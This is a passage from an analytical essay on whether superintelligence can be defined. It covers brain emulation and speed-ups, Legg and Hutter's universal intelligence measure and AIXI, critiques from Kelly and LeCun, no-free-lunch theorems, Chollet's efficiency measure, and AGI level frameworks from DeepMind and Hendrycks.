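Rapaport's other main reply is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. People drive cars and hold conversations with a very incomplete understanding of the world, and they make mistakes. A machine that made no more mistakes than we do would count as AGI. Landgrebe and Smith answer that even an approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as a claim about how much computation a complete model would need, but he seems to me to miss the worrying part, which is that small errors grow.

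A weather model has the same problem. Within a few weeks its storms no longer match the real ones, but they are still realistic. An emulated engineer would soon be thinking different thoughts from the original, but could still be good at engineering. AGI requires a mind that works, and that mind doesn't have to predict what one particular person will think next. The serious errors are those that stop the model from working at all. The fly network had one of these before the researchers adjusted it. After a burst of input, about two thirds of its odour cells kept firing with no odour present.

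Which details a model must include to avoid such failures is an empirical question, which Zanichelli and colleagues call central and unresolved. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is pessimistic about emulation for less sweeping reasons than Landgrebe and Smith. In *Everything and More* (2022) he argues that it is no more compelling than other remote routes to superintelligence, and de Villiers-Botha cites him for the point that human cognition remains poorly understood. If some memories or skills depend on molecules inside the neurons, for instance, a scan of the wiring would miss them. A usable copy would then require far more data, which would delay emulation but would not rule it out.

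Rapaport also rejects the first step of the argument, because AI researchers want to reproduce what the brain achieves, which doesn't require copying the brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." This is a good defence of AGI, but it weakens the view that only AGI is grounded. AI that doesn't copy the brain may not be limited to human ability, just as aircraft without feathers were not limited to the speed of birds. Rapaport doesn't go that far, and says he doesn't advocate machines that surpass us.

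### Faster and more numerous copies

Even a faithful copy of a human brain could exceed human ability in some respects. If a laboratory emulated the brain of an ordinary structural engineer, it could run the emulation on a faster computer and make many copies of it. The premise that made AGI seem possible, that a computer can do what a brain does, therefore also supports Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence.

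At 1,000 times normal speed, a year of thinking takes about 8.8 hours, so the emulated engineer would complete a forty-year career in about fifteen days. The laboratory could make a hundred copies without paying for another scan, and together they would do 4,000 years of work in the same period.

This answers part of de Villiers-Botha's argument. She is right that copying a brain doesn't explain how to reach superintelligence if superintelligence means a better kind of thinking. But the other two forms could be reached by running the copy on faster computers and on more of them.

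It is less clear that the result would count as superintelligence. The engineer reaches the same judgments as before, only sooner. Her copies start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so if she tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, a hundred of them checking one another's calculations may all overlook it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong forum memo, considers using emulations to "scale trusted human cognition" while others develop superintelligence, which suggests that its author regards a large number of emulated people as something less than superintelligence.

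The laboratory could improve on this by having its copies study different subjects. Six years of training in chemistry would take one of them about 53 hours. It could also scan the best living specialist in every field instead of one ordinary engineer. Together, their copies would match the best human in each field and, at 1,000 times the speed, would reach the answer sooner on a problem that needs only thought. They might do no better than we would on a problem that no human could solve in any amount of time. Whether that counts as "much smarter than the best human brains" depends on whether speed is part of being smart. Bostrom's label for the speed form, "weak superintelligence", seems about right.

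Speed also helps less when the work depends on the outside world. If the engineer asks a human colleague a question and gets a reply in an hour, she experiences a wait of 42 days. Waiting 28 days for a concrete sample to harden would feel like 77 years. De Villiers-Botha points out that problems such as climate change persist partly because many people and governments follow their short-term interests. A thousand fast engineers could design better power stations but would still have to persuade people to build them.

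### What the hardware would have to do

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of one mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed no more than that, which is probably optimistic, a whole human brain would need roughly 26 to 340 quadrillion calculations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips has 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would require 4,500 to 9,000 of them. Large AI data centres already contain more chips than that. The requirements for small brains are modest, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly network of 166,700 neurons running on a single chip.

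Running one emulation 1,000 times faster takes 1,000 times as many calculations a second, the same as running 1,000 copies at normal speed, but it needs no extra memory, while the copies need 1,000 times as much. However, communication limits how fast an emulation can run. In a brain, a signal typically takes a millisecond or more to get from one neuron to the next. At 1,000 times normal speed, the computer has a microsecond to deliver it, and light travels only 300 metres in that time. The connections between chips are already one of the main bottlenecks at normal speed. Good thought a machine's components might be about a million times faster than neurons. At a million times normal speed, light would travel only 30 centimetres in the time available, so an emulation that filled a building could not run that fast.

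Known physics seems to allow an emulated brain to run at 1,000 times human speed, though no existing machine could run a detailed model of a human brain that fast. Physics also seems to allow the scan that AGI by emulation would need, though no existing scanner could perform it. Someone who accepts AGI because a future scanner could copy a brain can't consistently reject speed superintelligence on the grounds that the computer doesn't exist yet.

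### Improving on the copy

Improving the quality of an emulation's thinking would require changing the emulation itself. Chalmers doubted that copying brains is an extendible method, but once an emulation existed, researchers could experiment on it in ways they can't with a living person. They could copy the engineer, strengthen one class of connections, see whether she solved more problems, and go back to the earlier version if she didn't. They could also record everything each simulated neuron did. It might be wrong to treat an emulated person this way.

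Minnick and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they turned down one class of connections in the fly. They could tell when they had found a good setting because biologists had already measured the same cells' activity in living flies. Researchers trying to make a human emulation smarter than any human would have no such measurements to aim for. They could only try changes and test the results, and most changes to a working brain would probably make it worse.

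A replica of the human brain appeals to De Villiers-Botha because it could work without a theory of the brain. But improving the replica would be much harder without such a theory. Fast emulated neuroscientists might eventually develop one, but the existence of the human brain is not evidence that they would.

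## A mathematical scale of intelligence with a maximum

Chalmers ranked mice, humans and machines by intelligence but had no way to measure the distances between them. Three years earlier, Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed a scale that would apply to all three. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced a range of experts' definitions to the single statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula.

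### How the score works

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter used rewards because nobody can explain a task in words to a rat or to most machines. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

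The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its score.
- **μ** is an environment. Legg and Hutter include every computable one, meaning every environment whose responses, or their probabilities, a program could work out. They argue that no known law of physics is uncomputable, so the real world probably qualifies.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, including while it is still learning. It lies between 0 and 1.
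- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, but a program that prints a trillion random digits has to contain more or less all of them.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- **Σ** means that we add up the results for all the environments.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

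Here is a toy version with three environments, two agents and invented numbers. The learner is a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards, and the specialist is a program that plays only a chess-like game.

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
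| Chess-like game | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32 + 0, or about 0.138. The specialist scores 0.1/8 + 0.2/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.020. The learner's score is about seven times the specialist's, even though the specialist plays its game perfectly. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program because Deep Blue can only play chess.

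This is a reasonable way to measure breadth, but it gives almost no weight to any one complicated subject. If the shortest description of a medical problem takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Two agents that differed only in their ability to solve that problem would have practically the same score, however much the difference mattered to patients.

### AIXI and the human score

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At every turn, AIXI considers all the environments that fit what it has observed so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring in each environment, then takes the first step of the best course. Legg and Hutter present it as a theoretical "super intelligent agent".

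Humans score lower than AIXI. Suppose an environment displays a hundred random digits at a time and gives a reward for repeating them in order. Anyone would understand the task after a few rounds, but hardly anyone could do it. Whenever a person fails to take the action with the highest expected reward, an agent that took that action and otherwise behaved the same would score higher. So something can be more intelligent than a human in a precise sense.

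However, this is a very weak result. A person with a voice recorder would also outscore the same person without one, and nobody would call the pair a superintelligence. The result doesn't show how far below the maximum humans are, because nobody has calculated a human score. Legg and Hutter suspected the human score might not be high compared with those of some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. But the simplest environments have the largest weights, and people should do well in those.

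No one can build AIXI either. No program can work out K for every environment, and even if one could, calculating future rewards would take far too long. Legg and Hutter's critics could therefore call the top of the scale a mathematical fiction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a partial answer, using a slightly different score in which later rewards count for less. A program could look up AIXI's actions for a limited number of initial turns in a stored table. With a long enough table, its score would be as close to AIXI's as we like.

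Such a program can exist mathematically, but it could hardly be built. If an environment can respond in ten ways at each turn, a table covering 100 turns needs about 10^100 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. To fill in the table, someone would also have to find out what AIXI would do. Legg and Hutter's scale is therefore useful for defining superintelligence but provides very little evidence about whether anyone could make one.

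Researchers have tried to turn the scale into a practical test. Legg and Hutter proposed running agents in a large random sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a measure that can be computed because it also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness later tried to approximate the scale in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The closest thing to a human score comes from the C-Test, an older, related test made up of letter puzzles graded by a similar measure of complexity. An easy puzzle is "a, d, g, j", with the answer "m", and a harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", with the answer "g". People have taken the C-Test, with plausible results, but it only tests whether they can predict and complete patterns, not whether they can act on the world and learn from the consequences.

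### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter assume a particular universal computer, the reference machine, which in effect fixes the language. Changing the language changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Each extra bit halves a weight, so even 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

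Suppose we score the two toy agents again using a language with built-in commands for the chess-like game. Describing the game now takes 2 bits, while the button environments take 8 and 10. The specialist's score rises to about 0.251 and the learner's falls to about 0.004, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter proved that this can happen to any agent, including AIXI. One simple proof uses an environment that gives no reward forever after the first action AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other first action. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also showed that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

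These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones behind their main results unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory rule for what counts as natural. A rule that the machine must be easy to simulate on some standard machine would still require someone to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, though they did not prove it. The weights also depend on accepting Occam's razor, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a basis for defining intelligence.

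### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a single scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, a parrot, an octopus and a squirrel. Zoologists measure many kinds of animal thinking, but they have no single measure that would settle the order. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than humans at most other things.

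Legg and Hutter describe similar difficulties with testing animals. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than with their other senses, so a test that relies on sight would underrate them. If we judged intelligence by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Kelly is right that there may be no correct order for the squirrel and the octopus. But superintelligence doesn't require us to put every mind in order. It is enough for a system to be better than humans at every ability that matters, in which case we do not have to decide how much each ability counts. In this table, again with invented scores, the first column takes the best person for each ability:

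| Ability | Best humans | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Designing experiments | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Negotiation | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Remembering places | 3 | 9 | 9 |

System A dominates the best humans, meaning that it beats them in every row. If we add up the scores, it leads 33 to 22. If we count negotiation ten times as heavily as the other abilities, it leads 114 to 85. It leads whatever weights we choose, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero.

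System B, by contrast, leads the humans by 32 to 22 if every ability counts equally, but loses by 77 to 85 if negotiation counts ten times as much as the others. Kelly's objection applies to it in full, because whether B is smarter than humans depends on how much each ability counts. The objection also applies to comparing A with B, since A negotiates better and B is better at mathematics. But A would be superhuman even if nobody could say whether it was smarter than B.

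Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He is predicting that nobody will build anything like System A, which makes sense only if we understand what such a system would be. The prediction therefore undermines his claim that the concept is meaningless.

Dominance also has a difficulty, because it depends on the list of abilities. Leike and Hutter proved that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. Wherever two agents first act differently, we can define an environment that rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. Such an environment might reward an agent only if it makes the same arithmetic mistake as a particular accountant. An agent that fails there doesn't necessarily lack any useful ability, so it seems fair to exclude that environment. But excluding it is a judgment about what matters, and people will disagree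 about harder cases, such as whether to include comforting a grieving friend.

Bostrom's definition avoids the artificial cases because it concerns fields such as science and social skills. It also allows a few exceptions, but doesn't specify which ones. And it requires a system to be "much" smarter, while the table shows only that A is better. To judge the size of the lead, we need a meaningful measure within each field, such as the proportion of diagnoses a doctor gets right, but not one that compares diagnosis with negotiation.

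If having many abilities made comparisons with humans meaningless, the concept of AGI would have the same problem, because a system cannot be "about as capable as humans" if nobody can compare its capabilities with ours. Kelly accepts this and denies that either humans or AI systems have general-purpose minds. The objection therefore does not support the view that only AGI is a grounded concept.

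### LeCun, Hassabis and specialised minds

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

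Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine (a computer that can in principle run any program), so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

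LeCun and three co-authors develop his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is in their view good at chess only compared with other people.

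Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here. "Given enough time and memory" is a very generous condition, since a program that tried every possible solution in turn would also succeed eventually. Legg and Hutter also observe that solving a problem in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence. Hassabis's stronger evidence is what people have done, such as developing science and building airliners. That shows a remarkable range, but it doesn't show that the range is unlimited.

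LeCun's position weakens the case for AGI as a term, but it makes superintelligence more plausible. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence. If human intelligence is a collection of skills that evolution tuned for survival, there is little reason to expect it to be near the maximum in mathematics or molecular biology. Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a goal for AI research. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. This is close to Bostrom's superintelligence, except that it concerns what a system can learn rather than what it can already do.

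They don't expect one all-purpose mind to achieve this. A system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do each job worse than a specialist, because the two jobs compete for limited resources. Kelly makes the same argument using the example of a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well.

This does constrain a system of fixed size, but a designer can also make the system bigger, unlike a brain, which has to fit in a skull. If a program sent every question to the best of a thousand specialist systems, the collection would answer each question as well as its best specialist could. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists in roughly this way. Such a collection might do badly at work that does not divide neatly between specialists. Someone designing a medicine, for example, has to consider chemistry, side effects, manufacturing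 and cost together.

### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997. Roughly, these theorems show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version that we can check by counting. Suppose a box has five switches, and each one, pressed alone, either lights a lamp or doesn't. There are 2^5, or 32, possible boxes. We press the first three switches one at a time, and the lamp lights each time. Four of the 32 boxes fit these results, and the fourth switch lights the lamp in two of them. If all 32 boxes were equally likely at the start, even the best possible learner could not use the three successes to predict the fourth switch better than a coin toss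 would.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that there is no such thing as general learning independent of the range of tasks. This is correct, and it rules out a system that is the best learner for every conceivable problem, but not superintelligence. Averaged over every conceivable problem, a mathematician does no better than a chimpanzee, so if this conclusion showed that nothing could be far more capable than humans, it would also show that humans are not far more capable than chimpanzees.

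The theorems have little effect on real comparisons because they treat all problems as equally likely, and nearly all possible problems are noise. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. The real world is much more regular. If three switches in a real box light the lamp, the fourth probably will too, because someone wired the box for a purpose. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data that are simple. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats intelligence as suited only to worlds with regularities.

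Legg and Hutter had given the same reply in 2007. Their score gives simple environments more weight, so the standard theorems don't apply to it. They allowed that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but knew of none. Leike and Hutter's enormous table shows that computability alone doesn't limit the score, at least in their version of it. Favouring simplicity may still give only a modest advantage. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search methods beat others when simpler problems are more likely, but finds the benefit "somewhat limited".

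### Scoring how efficiently a system learns

All of these comparisons concern how well a system performs. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy performance with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure takes four things into account:

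- the scope, or range of tasks
- the priors, or what the system knew at the start
- the experience it had while learning
- the generalisation difficulty, or how far the tasks differ from what it has already met

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent. He also designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of learning.

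The table of AIXI's actions would score near the maximum on the measure of Legg and Hutter, who say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. It would score very badly on Chollet's measure, because all its skill was there from the start. The two approaches overlap, though, since an agent that learns slowly earns less reward along the way and so also loses points on Legg and Hutter's scale.

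Chollet defines intelligence relative to a particular range of tasks and thinks researchers should compare general AI with humans. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that researchers should measure how fast a system learns, but see no reason to use humans as the standard. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning covers everything we mean by intelligence. An experienced surgeon who learns slowly but rarely makes a mistake is a possible counterexample, unless we call her skilled rather than intelligent.

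By Chollet's standard, a superintelligence would have to learn new skills from much less experience than the best human learners need. A system that outperformed every specialist after training on millions of books might fail that test, but it would meet Bostrom's definition, which applies regardless of how an intellect acquired its abilities. A system that could master any subject from a single textbook would meet Chollet's standard, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition until it had studied the textbooks.

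## Google DeepMind's levels, with superintelligence as the top one

Legg later worked on a much more practical scale at Google DeepMind, one that needs no formula. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, proposes grading AI systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The paper proposes terms and does not include a test.

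### The grid

The grid has six levels of performance and two of generality. The examples date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues call their placing approximate.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
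| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet; this is ASI |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To grade a system's written English, for instance, we would compare it with the writing of people who are fluent and literate in English. Without that condition, a system that translated Finnish into Korean very poorly would beat more than 99% of adults, since hardly anyone can translate between those languages.

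The system imagined earlier, which beats 95% of professionals at every kind of desk work, would be an Expert AGI. Even an Exceptional system could rank far below the best humans. If a million people work as accountants, 10,000 of them might still be better at accounting than a system at the 99th percentile.

The levels help sort out what people mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues match Legg's description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, to Competent AGI. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, one level below superintelligence. Two researchers who claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGI meant something like Emerging AGI.

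Superintelligence is therefore the top grade of AGI on this scale, not a separate kind of thing. Anyone who uses the scale but thinks only AGI is well defined has to explain why "better than 99% of skilled adults" has a clear meaning and "better than all of them" does not. The scale helps define superintelligence but doesn't show that it can be built. The lack of examples doesn't favour AGI over superintelligence either, because in 2023 no general AI was rated above Emerging.

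The standard for ASI is also lower than Bostrom's. A system only slightly better than the best human at most tasks could qualify, whereas Bostrom's definition requires it to be "much smarter."

Morris and colleagues already place some narrow systems at the Superhuman level. They include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists. A calculator also beats everyone at arithmetic, but they put it at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI. ASI would perform at the Superhuman level across a much wider range of tasks.

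Morris and colleagues add that a superintelligence might have skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Any success at such a task would be superhuman, so a program that correctly interpreted one bat call in fifty would outperform every human even though it would be of little use.

### Combining the scores

Morris and colleagues say that a system must do "most" cognitive tasks well to reach a level. They later say they expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, and give 90% as an example of a possible rule without adopting it. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required.

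These choices can matter more than the system's abilities. Here are invented results for one system on five tasks:

| Task | Position among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Writing software | better than everyone |
| Solving mathematical problems | better than everyone |
| Drafting contracts | better than everyone |
| Diagnosing illness from medical records | 92nd percentile |
| Learning a new job over a month | 30th percentile |

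If we count "better than everyone" as 100, four reasonable-sounding rules put this system at four different levels:

| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the tasks must reach the level | three of five are at 100 | Superhuman, so ASI |
| Four tasks in five must reach it | four of five are at 92 or above | Expert |
| The average must reach it | (100 + 100 + 100 + 92 + 30) ÷ 5 = 84.4 | Competent |
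| The weakest task must reach it | 30 | Emerging |

Under the majority rule, the system counts as a superintelligence even though most people would learn a new job better than it would. That is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's "practically every field". The result also depends on how finely we divide the tasks. Suppose we replace the last task with three: learning a procedure, remembering clients and following a long project. If the system is at the 30th percentile on each, only three of its seven results are at 100, and the majority rule makes it an Expert AGI, even though the system itself has not changed.

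An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses at the middle levels, but not at the top. No task can score more than 100, so the average reaches 100 only if the system beats everyone at every task.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a version of the weakest-task rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, takes an agent's worst result in each family, and requires every family to pass the threshold for a level. High scores elsewhere therefore can't mask a serious weakness. But on a long list of professional tasks, no human would qualify even as Competent, because nobody matches the median working lawyer, doctor and programmer in all three fields. Morris and colleagues similarly observe that people are generally intelligent without being consistently good at everything.

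The best rule for superintelligence is probably that a machine must be able to do a high share of all tasks and must have a few compulsory abilities. Learning from experience is a better candidate for a compulsory ability than a single skill like writing jokes, because a machine that can't learn from experience will have trouble in every job that changes.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues did choose a set of abilities and a rule for combining them. They define an AGI as an AI with at least the breadth and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. Their abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has sixteen broad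 abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

Each of the ten remaining abilities is worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues divide them into smaller skills and describe tasks for each, with examples, so that anyone can test a system and grade the answers by hand. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
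|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, such as recalling what it discussed with someone the day before. It also got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. One sample question is how Napoleon won a campaign in South Africa, where he never fought.

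The total depends heavily on the rule for combining the ten scores. If the lowest score set the total, both models would get 0 and the 30-point improvement would disappear. If storing memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get about 32. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a total of 90 but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory is a stable basis for the test, but that the weights, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the rule for adding up the scores are still matters of discretion.

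The scores are also old, so a score of 57 is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes its figures from the same 2025 table.

The scale stops at 100 because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately compare AI with one highly proficient person rather than with the combined knowledge of all well-educated people. Once a system matches that person, further ability earns no more points. GPT-5 already has the full 10 points for mathematics, so a system that could also prove important new theorems would get the same score. Reading a thousand times faster than a human would earn no more points than reading at a human pace.

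Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's 2014 wording. A superintelligence in that sense might not score 100. One of their speed tests is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and a system could do badly on it and still meet Bostrom's definition.

### Profiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

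They propose testing a system in three stages:

1. Give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keep the questions private so that it cannot have trained on them, and have an independent body check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

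The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. A system might be above the human median in eight faculties and below it in attention and learning. Burnell and colleagues would expect such a system to struggle with some real work. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to create those tests.

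The comparison group is less demanding than the one in the 2023 grid, which was adults with the relevant skill. A system could solve chemistry problems better than 99% of people who finished school and still be worse than most chemists. Burnell and colleagues caution that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

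They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has an extraordinary talent for one kind of puzzle. A sample of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. If it does, the maximum rises sharply, while the median hardly changes. To show that a machine is superhuman, we would have to look for the most talented people, and we could never be sure we had found them.

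Hendrycks's and Burnell's groups also disagree about what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search engine attached to a language model as a workaround that can hide the model's poor memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and may do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles.

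Morris and colleagues also ask whether human participants should be able to use tools, including AI. A chess champion with a chess program is much harder to beat than one without. If we allow people the best available AI tools, the standard for superintelligence rises whenever those tools improve.

### How much better is "much better"?

Percentiles stop at 100, so they cannot express how far a system is ahead of everyone. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead uses the gap between people as a unit. It defines ASI as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. It uses a separate term, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", for a system that is at least as good as the top experts at virtually everything.

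This is the most precise version of Bostrom's "much" so far, but it still requires a suitable measure for each task. Suppose someone hides 100 errors in a large computer program. The median professional finds 60 and the best finds 75, a gap of 15. A superintelligence would have to find 30 more than the best human, or 105, which is impossible because there are only 100 errors.

The result is different if we compare the errors they miss. The median professional misses 40 and the best misses 25, a ratio of 1.6. To beat the best by twice that gap, measured in ratios, a system could miss only about 10 errors, which is 25 divided by 1.6 twice. A system that found 90 of the errors would therefore qualify.

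Neither way of counting is obviously wrong. The difficulty arises because some tasks have little headroom, meaning that the best human performance is close to the best possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult already plays perfectly. The words "virtually all" allow for a few such tasks, but if many important tasks had little headroom, nothing could meet the definition, however intelligent it was.

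AI Futures Project uses the definition in a forecasting model but has no test for whether an AI meets it. The model mainly tracks how good AI is at AI research, and the project says its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough.

### When people can no longer set or mark the test

Testing for AGI is fairly straightforward in principle. People write questions they know the answers to, and then other people and the machine try to answer them. This method works less well as machines improve.

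The simplest problem arises when a system gets everything right. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 100% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest section of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. If two systems get full marks, the test cannot show which is better or by how much. Test writers can produce harder questions, but if they have to know the answers, they cannot ask a question that none of them could answer.

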